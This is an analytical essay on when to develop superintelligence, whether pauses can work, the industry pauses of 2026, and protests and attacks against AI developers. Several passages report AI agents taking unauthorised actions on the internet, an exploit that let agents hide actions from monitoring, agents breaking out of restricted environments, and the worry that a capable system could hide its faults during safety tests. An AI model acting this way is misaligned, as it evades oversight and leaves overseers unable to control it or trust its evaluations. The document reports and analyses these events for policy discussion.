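Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) makes a well-known argument for patience, based on how many people could live if humanity spread into space. Each year of delay in developing the necessary technology loses an immense number of possible lives, but only a tiny fraction of the total, because the universe will remain usable for billions of years. Extinction would lose all of them. He estimated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

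*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies "Astronomical Waste" as the foundation for treating AI differently from housing, medicine or even war, and argues against doing so. The objection has some merit, because few people would give up everything they have for a tiny improvement in the odds of a distant future. But people can think extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths it involves without accepting the ten million years.

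The impersonal view doesn't recommend waiting forever, either. In a 2021 model that Bostrom cites, Binder weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the danger that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease, wipes out humanity first. Waiting makes the launch safer but leaves people exposed to everything else for longer. If h is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, and safety work reduces the launch risk at rate r, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

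p = h/(h + r)

This is almost the same as Bostrom's formula. The main difference is that it uses the yearly chance of extinction instead of the much larger yearly chance that an individual dies. If the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year and safety gains are 10% a year, the highest acceptable risk is about 1%, compared with 18.6% in Bostrom's basic model. From a starting risk of 50%, the delay is 38 years instead of 9.4.

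The gap is just as wide when the danger seems small. Someone who puts the present risk at 5% and assumes the same safety gains should favor launching at once if only existing people count, but waiting about 16 years on Binder's model. So two people can agree on all the facts about AI and still disagree about whether to slow down.

Binder concluded from his model that people who care mainly about their own survival will accept larger risks than is best for humanity, and so will a government that fears losing a war. Publishing a new safety technique could then make matters worse, if it lowers the risk just enough for them to launch but not enough to make the launch a good idea for everyone else.

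### Which inputs decide the answer

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the example with a 50% risk and safety gains of 10% a year.

| Change to the basic model | Highest acceptable risk | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| Success brings unlimited life, not 1,400 years | 19.2% | 9.1 years |
| Success adds only 20 years of life | 6.4% | 19.5 years |
| Ordinary medicine doubles remaining life to 80 years | 10.0% | 15.3 years |
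| Extinction matters, at 1% a year from other causes (Binder) | 8.7% | 16.6 years |
| Extinction matters, at 0.1% a year from other causes (Binder) | 0.9% | 37.7 years |

A number larger than 1,400 years would hardly have changed the timing, though some readers complained that the figure was arbitrary and that a larger one would have made the case for haste overwhelming. A partly good outcome would change the timing a lot. If superintelligence turned out to be a powerful but ordinary medical researcher that added 20 years to people's lives, the best delay would double.

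Medical progress without superintelligence deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Bostrom agrees that good anti-ageing drugs would justify a much longer wait, because fewer people would die in the meantime, and he calculates the effect of a collapse in the death rate. But he doesn't estimate how likely such drugs are, so his main results leave out this possibility. Campaigners who want to prohibit superintelligence but keep narrow AI tools for medicine can reply that those tools, if they work, would reduce the number of deaths during a delay.

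Yudkowsky and Soares think that catastrophe is nearly certain and that present methods have little hope of reducing the risk. With a starting risk of 99% and safety gains of 1% a year, even Bostrom's basic model gives a delay of 35.5 years, and with no safety progress the delay is permanent. They could accept his moral assumptions and still want their treaty, so changing their minds would take arguments about AI rather than morality.

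Amodei's position is harder to classify. He thinks the risks can be made very small, and he wants an extra year or two. If only existing people count and the risk is now 5%, the basic model justifies even a seven-month delay only if safety work removes about half of the risk each year. An extra year or two makes more sense if he also cares about later generations, or if he thinks the risk is much higher now than it will be at the end.

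The benefit of his proposed speed limit depends even more on how quickly safety work proceeds. If a company waits 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and safety work reduces risk by 70% a year, the rate in Bostrom's burst, the wait removes about a quarter of the risk. At 10% a year, it removes less than 3%. Anthropic's 14-day wait would remove less than 5% even at the 70% rate.

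The first thing to estimate is therefore the rate of safety progress, but nobody knows how to measure it. The probability of catastrophe is itself a guess, so any estimate of how fast it is falling is even less certain. A slowdown could also change that rate. Companies might move researchers and chips to safety work, as in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, or they might stop work altogether. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong, and in several of them the delay does not improve safety. Anyone who proposes a ten-year delay should be able to say what researchers would do in that time and how to tell by the third year whether it was working.

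## Whether a slowdown can be carried out without backfiring

In Bostrom's formulas, one decision-maker can set the launch date. In practice, companies and governments want different dates, and the methods they use to delay a launch have side effects, some of which could leave people in more danger than no delay would. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. How likely each is depends mostly on who pauses. Bostrom separates three cases: a leading developer uses its lead to pause, a government imposes a moratorium, or several states agree on a prohibition.

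### A company spends its lead

If one developer reaches a dangerous level of capability some months before anyone else, it could use part of that time for extra tests and precautions and still launch first. Only the company's own managers have to agree, so this requires no new law or inspectorate. The pause also ends by itself when a competitor catches up, which makes it very unlikely to become permanent. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive for these reasons.

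Its weakness is that leads are short. Bostrom writes that it is unclear who is ahead at present, and that whatever lead they have amounts to a small number of months. If the next developer is less careful, a pause could also hand the launch to the wrong company. Take a made-up case in which the leader's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe now and a pause would lower this to 15%, while a hastier rival's system would have a 40% chance. If the pause gives the rival a probability q of launching first, the overall risk is

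15% × (1 − q) + 40% × q

which is lower than 20% only when q is below one in five. If the rival were as careful as the leader, with a risk of 20%, the pause would lower the overall risk at any q short of certainty. So a company thinking about a pause has to judge both how close its rivals are and how careful they are. It will probably be too harsh on the second point, since most companies think they are more careful than their competitors.

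According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Because the model already existed, the delay gave Anthropic more time to prepare for its use but did not stop anyone from training the next one.

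That same February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous models. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops alone in a close race may gain little safety and lose its influence over the others. But companies are also most tempted to cut corners in a close race, and the public can no longer count on Anthropic to pause in one.

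Amodei's alternative is a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and its competitors copy it to avoid losing recruits and customers. Amodei writes that Anthropic tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which practice attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in it. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects in thezvi that Anthropic's race to superintelligence induces others to race too, and points to Amodei's admission that a company can still raise standards from second place. This is a good objection, because if second place is nearly as good for raising standards, a company can use its lead to take precautions, and a company that refuses to do so needs some other reason.

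Bostrom suggests that the company in second place may also agree to halt if the case for more precautions is clear and strong, perhaps after nudging from its government. The pause then lasts until the third company catches up, and continues only if that company also agrees, and so on. If many companies are close together, one of them soon refuses.

### A government imposes a moratorium

A legislature or regulator can make every company in its territory stop at once. No domestic competitor gains on another, and the pause can outlast any single company's lead. The main worry is that the work moves somewhere worse, which could happen in four steps:

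1. The law stops large training runs in one country.
2. Customers and investors still want more capable AI.
3. Money, researchers and rented computing power go to countries without such a law, or to developers who hide what they are doing.
4. The companies that obey the law fall behind, and these are likely to be the more careful ones.

Advocates of a slowdown can answer that the most advanced AI work is hard to move. It takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make, and data centres that take years to build. A government that stops its own companies can also restrict chip exports, a policy Amodei supports. This is a strong answer for a pause of a year or two. Over a longer period, other countries can build their own chip industries, and better methods let developers do the same work with fewer chips.

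Lawmakers are also likely to exempt national security. The armed forces and intelligence agencies could then hire the idle researchers and take over the idle chips. Research would continue with less outside scrutiny and more attention to destructive uses, and Bostrom thinks the work on alignment might be less competent. He also worries that a few people in government would control a system that nobody else had, and could use it to seize power or stay in power illegally.

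A law could omit the military exemption, or require military projects to pass the same tests under evaluators with security clearance. Either approach would probably need an agreement with other states, because a government is unlikely to restrict its own armed forces while a rival's remain unrestricted. A purely national moratorium would probably exempt the military.

Badly written rules might make companies spend their effort on paperwork that slows useful products and does nothing about the real dangers. A law could instead allow development whenever a system meets a safety standard, which Bostrom thinks might be better than a ban in theory. It is difficult, however, to write a standard precise enough to apply.

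If a government imposes a pause too early and nothing seems to come of it, people will be less willing to accept another when it would be useful. Unheeded warnings can have the same effect if no catastrophe follows. Advocates can partly protect themselves by naming the capability or accident that should trigger a pause, so that a year without either doesn't count against them.

### States agree on a limit and check each other

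An international agreement would address the problem of work moving abroad if all the states with large numbers of chips joined, including at least the United States and China. These states would face the same prisoner's dilemma as the companies, so the agreement's effectiveness would depend on how well compliance could be verified. Bostrom fears that some parties would cheat, or that accusations of cheating would themselves start a conflict.

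AI is easier to monitor than most software because training a leading model takes so much equipment. Inspectors could track chips from the factory to their buyers, and look for large data centres using satellite images and electricity records. They would then have to establish what the chips were being used for. This is simplest if the chips are supposed to be idle, which Bostrom suggests inspectors could confirm at the biggest AI centres. If the chips are allowed to serve ordinary customers, it is much harder to prove that nobody is also using them to train a forbidden model, especially if the owners want to keep their software secret.

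Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), describe six largely independent ways for states to verify compliance with AI agreements. Some rely on security features inside the chips or on monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several methods at once. But many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined opponent. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted governments to support work on such tools. An agreement made before they are ready would have to rely on keeping data centres idle and on human inspectors.

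Declared data centres are easier to check than undeclared ones. If a forbidden training run uses 5% of the machines at the declared sites, and inspectors examine 60 machines there at random, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one machine used in the run (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If the run takes place at an undeclared site, the chance is zero, however many declared machines they examine. Accounting for every chip therefore matters more than inspecting the known ones thoroughly, and the chips that companies sold before anyone kept records are a serious gap.

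In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system that gives some idea of what inspectors can expect. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes. Outsiders with good access can evidently find important faults. But these reviewers had the company's cooperation, which the inspectors of a rival state could not count on, and they still relied partly on its word that the faults were fixed.

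A long agreement would also become harder to enforce over time. If better methods halve the number of chips needed for a dangerous system every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years. Inspectors would start with a few enormous buildings and end up having to watch small firms and university laboratories. A modest inspectorate could then grow into the heavy control apparatus that Bostrom worries about, with a totalitarian world government as the extreme case. Yudkowsky and Soares would slow the trend by banning research into more efficient methods, but enforcing that ban would require policing research.

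Defenders of a treaty can argue that states already inspect nuclear material and chemical plants without becoming police states. A treaty could also limit inspections to industrial sites and make the inspectors' powers expire. These are good answers for an agreement that lasts a few years, but over decades they depend on how fast AI methods improve, and nobody can promise that inspections will stay limited to industrial sites.

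A more limited deal would avoid much of this. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, neither could pause alone for long, but Bostrom thinks both might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period while they worked on urgent safety problems. Inspectors would only need to check the biggest data centres, and a small secret project would have little time to get ahead. However, the period might end with the problems unsolved.

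### Why a pause could end in a jump

During a pause in training, chipmakers may keep making chips and researchers may keep improving algorithms. This would create an *overhang*, a stock of chips and better algorithms that developers could use all at once when the pause ends. AI might then improve more suddenly than it would have without a pause, and people would have no chance to learn from the intermediate systems.

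The size of the jump depends on how long the pause lasts and what other progress continues during it. Suppose, for illustration, that each year the stock of AI chips doubles and better methods double what each chip can do. The effective computing power available would then quadruple each year.

| What stops during the pause | Jump after six weeks | After six months | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
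| Training only | 1.2 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| Training and growth in the stock of chips | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| Training, chip growth and research into methods | None | None | None |

Overhang is therefore a weak objection to a delay of a few weeks but a strong one to a long pause that stops only training. A broader pause reduces the overhang but needs more policing, so proposals that try to avoid overhang face the problem of the control apparatus instead.

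Another reply is that chipmakers might produce less if their customers could not use the chips to train larger models, though a pause with a known end date would give companies a reason to stockpile. Governments could also limit how fast developers scale up afterward. If developers could increase their computing power only fourfold a year after a two-year pause, progress would resume at its old speed, two years behind, with no jump. But the pause would not really be over, because the limit would have to stay in force for as long as the overhang lasted. A developer that ignored the limit could use 16 times as much computing power as everyone else, so the temptation to cheat would be greatest just as the pause was due to end.

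### How a temporary pause becomes permanent

A pause can last longer than its purpose requires without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to a person who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water. When the launch date arrives, the decision-makers say "not today", and they say it again on the next date. Even decision-makers without weak will could keep delaying. If they are always fairly young and healthy, each generation of them may have good selfish reasons to wait another few decades.

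A law that forbids an AI system until its developer proves it safe may never allow one, because a capable system could hide its faults during the tests. Officials would also have more reason to refuse approval than to grant it. People will blame them if they approve a system that does great harm, but few will blame them for the loss of medical discoveries that a forbidden system would have made.

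Some temporary pauses have become permanent, while others have ended as planned. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended its plans to extend the life of its nuclear power stations and shut the oldest ones for what was supposed to be three months. The government then decided to close all its stations, and the last three shut in 2023. Molecular biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, agreed on safety precautions at a conference the next year, and resumed the work. One difference is that the biologists spent their pause writing rules for starting again. Another is that Germany already had a powerful movement that wanted its nuclear stations closed. Some people calling for an AI pause would likewise be happy for it never to end.

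The best reply from advocates is that extinction, unlike a ban, cannot be reversed. This is close to decisive for people who give much weight to later generations. It is less persuasive on the person-affecting view, because the deaths of people during an unnecessary extension are also irreversible. Bostrom himself thinks competition among many developers would probably prevent endless postponement. He is more concerned about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion, the kind of body a strict treaty would need.

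A pause could lapse automatically unless a named body voted to renew it and published its reasons. This would prevent the pause from continuing through inertia, but deadlock could end it while the system was still dangerous. If the pause renewed automatically, deadlock could keep it in place after the danger had passed. Which default is worse depends on the probability of catastrophe, so people who disagree about that probability will also disagree about the default.

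### What the pauses of 2026 have shown

The pauses companies made in 2026 were all partial. The summer pauses stopped some *reinforcement learning*, the stage in which developers train a model by rewarding it for good results.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a reason besides the attack: preliminary evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might be able to cause critical damage by hacking. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and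 restarted it on 28 August.

In *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic temporarily halted some reinforcement learning after agents in its test environments took unauthorised action on the internet. In *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, Mills and Sabin (2026) point out that the company had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed.

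| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Hugging Face attack; warning signs about Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models for deployment; largest planned run | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised actions by Claude agents | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |
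| Anthropic, from November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, to January |

The companies used the time to improve their security. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring during its autumn delay, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses before it resumed training. This gives some support to Bostrom's view that developers learn fast when they can study the system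 that worries them, but the companies mostly learned about their own security, and fixing flaws in the systems that contain an AI is easier than making the AI itself safe.

The summer pause also shows how easily a company can resume too soon. In August OpenAI described new controls to keep risky work off the internet and said it had started putting them in place. The next month a research model got through a configuration error. The second pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI alone decided when to end each pause. By November it was training its frontier models without live internet access, which would have been a sensible condition for resuming in August.

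Such precautions are expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, and it reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that spends this much while its competitors don't will fall behind, which is an argument for requiring all of them to do the same monitoring. The expense is also a reason to take OpenAI's concern seriously, since few firms would spend that much on a publicity stunt.

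Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, or will see the day when it starts. The company had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors in the prospectus it filed in October. The blog takes this as a sign of spin, but accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law therefore provides a crude check on whether the delay happened, but not on whether the security work was good enough.

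Critics also object that the delays are too short to matter. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that recursive self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude models to reach the dangerous level. Anthropic's 14-day wait would then add 84 days in total. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two Amodei has asked for. That makes the legal proposal much more serious than the voluntary one, if work really stops during the wait. Anthropic exempts safety and security research from its own wait, and a company that decides for itself what counts as safety research can still do a lot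 of work in two weeks.

The year provided no clean test of how competition affects a slowdown, because both companies paused in the same summer and continued to sell their existing models. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released new models in September, before the delay, and in November, during it. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is little evidence of what investors thought of the delay. A pause long enough for a company to lose its best customers would be a much harder test of its resolve.

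As of early December, Anthropic was due to start pretraining in January and had paused the general release of new frontier models. OpenAI had resumed training two months earlier, but according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, it was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and requiring a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next.

Governments had done less. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, and none of those measures requires anyone to slow down. The auditors could still be useful later, because a limit on training would need people who already know how the companies work.

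Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, with another exchange due by November. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei applauded the reporting channel in his November essay. The channel could help prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack, which any later agreement would need, but it doesn't limit what either country may build. At the end of 2026, every actual pause still depended on a company's own decision.

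### A checklist for a concrete proposal

- Who could carry on with the work, and are they more or less careful than the people who would have to stop?
- Does the proposal cover military and intelligence projects? If not, who would supervise them?
- Could inspectors find a secret training run with tools that exist today, including one at an undeclared site?
- What happens to chip production and research during the pause, and how quickly may developers scale up afterwards?
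- Who decides that the pause is over, on what evidence, and what happens if they cannot agree?
- What new powers would enforcement create, and when would those powers expire?
- What safety work would people do with the time, and who outside the companies could tell whether it had succeeded?

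## The record of protest, threats and attacks against AI developers

Because the companies themselves decided on every pause in 2026, people who want a slowdown have taken their case to the companies' offices as well as to lawmakers. Nearly all of them have protested peacefully. A few have broken the law, and in April 2026 two attacks on people's homes could have killed someone.

A hunger strike, a blockade and a firebombing endanger different people, and different people have to deal with them, though a company that has all three outside its offices within fourteen months may see them as one growing threat. *Direct action* is protest that disrupts its target instead of only addressing the public or lawmakers. *Civil disobedience* is open, non-violent lawbreaking by people who accept the legal consequences. *Violence* is a physical attack on people, or on property in a way that endangers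 them. By this definition, setting fire to a house with people in it is violence even if everyone gets out unhurt, while breaking the windows of an empty office at night is property damage.

| Kind of action | Example | Who is in danger | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful protest | March past AI offices in London, February 2026 | Nobody | The companies, if they choose to answer |
| Hunger strike | Fast outside Anthropic, September 2025 | The striker | The company, and doctors |
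| Civil disobedience | Blockade of OpenAI, February 2025 | Possibly people behind the locked door | Police and courts, as for any minor offence |
| Disrupting an event | Pull the Plug at a London dinner, autumn 2026 | Usually nobody | The event's organisers |
| Property damage | Broken windows at an institute in Montreal, September 2026 | Anyone inside | Police |
| Threats | Lockdown at OpenAI, November 2025 | Staff, if the threat is serious | Police and company security, at once |
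| Attack on people | Attacks on two homes, April 2026 | Residents and neighbours | Police and prosecutors |

### Marches and hunger strikes

PauseAI began in Utrecht in May 2023 and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the group took its name from the six-month pause letter, and that the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, is now its largest single funder. PauseAI lobbies, hands out leaflets and marches, and it rejects any protest that breaks the law.

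On 28 February 2026 more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta, according to PauseAI (2026), whose British branch helped organise the march. They wanted the companies' heads to say publicly that they would support a pause. The organisers called it the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI, which shows how small the movement still was. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a coalition of people with different worries, including safety, labour, art and democracy, who all thought AI should slow down. The march ended in an assembly, where the marchers discussed their fears in small groups.

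Volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI doubled that summer to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They reached 681 in the week in September when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The figures are PauseAI's own and come from a newspaper report that the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva reposted in October. Some of the people who signed up after alarming news will never come to a meeting.

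Stop AI is more confrontational than PauseAI. Its two founders belonged to PauseAI until Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch, expelled them for wanting to break the law. In September 2025 one of them began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, living on vitamins and electrolytes. Other protesters fasted outside Google DeepMind's office in London. The strikes got a fair amount of press coverage, but neither company responded, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026).

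A hunger strike on public ground is normally lawful and endangers only the striker. It still puts pressure on a company, which may reasonably fear that giving in to one striker would encourage others. But the company could have sent someone out to talk to him without giving in. Silence makes it easier for more extreme activists to argue that peaceful protest gets no answer.

### Blockades and interrupted events

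The best-documented act of civil disobedience took place on 22 February 2025. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business After Chaining Doors*, members of Stop AI chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's offices and sat down in front of it. Police told them they were on private property and could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused to move, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

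One of the protesters was Wynd Kaufmyn, an engineer and professor in her late sixties. She faced misdemeanour charges and was prepared to serve time if it helped to spread the group's warnings, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. In 2026 a jury convicted her of trespass, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. She surrendered in August, as Note's *The first anti-AI protester to be jailed has a message* reports, and gave an interview from the county jail.

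She was probably the first person to go to jail after being convicted for protesting against AI. Democracy Now! and others introduced her as probably the first to go to jail for it, but Goldman reports that the Stop AI founder who had fasted outside Anthropic was booked into the same jail in December 2025, accused of defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may "endanger public safety as a means to an end". Khan (2026), writing for a human rights group in *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI*, condemned the imprisonment as a punishment for non-violent protest. Jenkins has a point, because a chained door could trap people in a fire, though her office's account mentions no injury. Khan is right that the protest was non-violent, but the right to protest doesn't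 include locking other people's doors, and the police had offered the protesters a place to continue a few feet away. Jail is much harder to justify for a misdemeanour in which nobody was hurt and the offender waited for the police.

Activists have also interrupted events. In November 2025 a member of Stop AI's legal defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. Serving a subpoena is lawful, but the choice of time and place made this one disruptive.

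Pull the Plug, a British group that started around the turn of 2026, specialises in such interruptions, though it also helped to organise the London march. It has about 300 members, mostly between 20 and 40, and its organisers say that an anonymous backer in the AI industry funds it. Two of its interruptions found their main audience online. In September one member climbed on a chair at a London AI conference and made a speech that drew 153,000 likes on Instagram. A few weeks later a group of four went to an industry dinner where an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak, and they unfurled a banner and shouted slogans while others wrestled them out of the room.

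Some of the group's activists came from Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, climate groups known for blocking roads. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, calls such tactics "extremely counterproductive". The group and PauseAI therefore disagree about methods, though they have marched together.

### Damage to property

The most frequent targets have been Flock Safety cameras, which use AI to read number plates and have little to do with superintelligence. People had destroyed more than 240 of them by early September 2026, according to a summary in the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) of *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. People who destroy these cameras are presumably objecting to surveillance, which a treaty on superintelligence would not address.

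Driverless taxis are another target. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, describes immobilising them in the street as an established protest tactic. It also reports that people have sabotaged them since Waymo, a sister company of Google, launched its service in San Francisco.

In September 2026 vandals in Montreal smashed windows at Mila, an AI research institute, and at a nearby software company, and left graffiti calling for data centres to be burned. Mila was an unlikely target for people who want AI to slow down, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists to have signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The vandals may not have known this, or they may have had a different complaint.

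In France and Germany, far-left or anarchist groups have claimed responsibility for criminal attacks on infrastructure, citing both AI and the climate crisis. It is hard to say in general whether such attacks count as violence. Damaging a power line endangers people who lose heating or the use of medical equipment, even if the attacker never sees them.

### Threats

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told the police that a 27-year-old man, the other founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. Goldman reports that he had allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders during an internal dispute, in which he reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI has said that it removed both founders in 2025 and that its current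 leaders are committed to non-violence.

The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton University project that tracks political violence, found at least six cases in the year to April 2026 in which people threatened or harassed local officials over AI policies or data centres, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. By July, violent threats against AI companies were rising and had begun to lead to real-world security incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. Part of the rise may be due to companies reporting more of the threats they receive, since they probably took hostile messages more seriously after the attack on Altman's home.

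Threats need their own category because they are a poor predictor of who will attack. *Assassination in the United States* (1999), by Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil of the US Secret Service, studied 83 people who had attacked a prominent person or come close to doing so. Fewer than one in ten had communicated a direct threat to the target or the police. Most people who send threats never attack anyone, but the threats still frighten their targets and are often crimes.

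### The attacks of April 2026

Shortly before one in the morning on 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son slept inside. The attacker left a note opposing data centres. Five days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning land in Gibson's district for a $500 million data centre. Gibson supported the project, but many residents feared it would pollute the area and use too much water and power. Police called the shooting a targeted attack, and the FBI joined the investigation. Exame reported in late October that there had been no arrest.

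Prosecutors allege that four days later, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw an incendiary device at Altman's house at about 4 a.m. and set fire to an outside gate. The fire hurt nobody. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, attacked the glass doors and told security guards that he meant to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. According to the federal complaint, he was carrying a document in which he opposed AI, stated his plan to kill Altman and listed other AI executives.

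California has charged the accused with attempted murder (two counts, according to Exame) and attempted arson. He also faces federal charges concerning explosives and an unregistered firearm, a term that includes firebombs under federal law. He has pleaded not guilty in both cases.

His mental state will probably be central to the state case. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time and is now receiving treatment. California lets some defendants with a mental illness receive treatment instead of standing trial, which is called *diversion*. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in June that the defence was seeking diversion. A month later, the court heard that he had a qualifying diagnosis, but the public defender said the defence was not pursuing diversion for now, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused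 of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial. In late October Exame reported the not-guilty pleas but no verdict.

Police have also considered whether he had help. Maxwell reports that they were trying to identify a young woman who phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout for him. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since she could have been a friend who knew nothing about his plans.

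The accused had some contact with both PauseAI and Stop AI. PauseAI says he joined its public chat server two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. Stop AI says he asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Both groups deny that he was ever a member. Investigators should be able to check these claims fairly easily against the chat records.

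On 12 April there was gunfire at Altman's home. Police later arrested two people, aged 25 and 23, who allegedly fired from a car and drove off. Two days after the gunfire, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels* that the house had been "attacked twice in three days", but noted that it was unclear whether the pair had targeted Altman. McCabe's October study, as summarised by Exame, counts only the Indianapolis shooting and the firebombing as attacks connected with AI. Without evidence of a motive, the gunfire does not belong on a list of attacks on AI developers.

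### Was it terrorism, and was it organised?

McCabe defines terrorism as violence by non-state actors who intend to kill and to advance a political aim by intimidating or coercing a wider audience. He concludes that both April attacks meet this definition. The broken windows in Montreal and the wrecked cameras would not, because nothing suggests that anyone intended to kill.

This is a sensible definition, but applying it to either case depends on facts that no court has established. Nobody knows who fired at Gibson's door, so we have to infer the shooter's intent from the shots and the note. In San Francisco, the alleged document points to a political aim, but a finding of psychosis could complicate any claim about the accused's intent. *Beyond Misuse*, an analysis published that April by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, also cautions that the allegations are unproven and that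 the grievances and targets do not fit neatly into familiar categories of terrorism.

The US attorney promised to prosecute the San Francisco case as domestic terrorism, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home charged*. Federal law defines domestic terrorism but doesn't make it a separate crime, so the charges concern explosives and a firearm. A terrorism label can still lead to a longer sentence.

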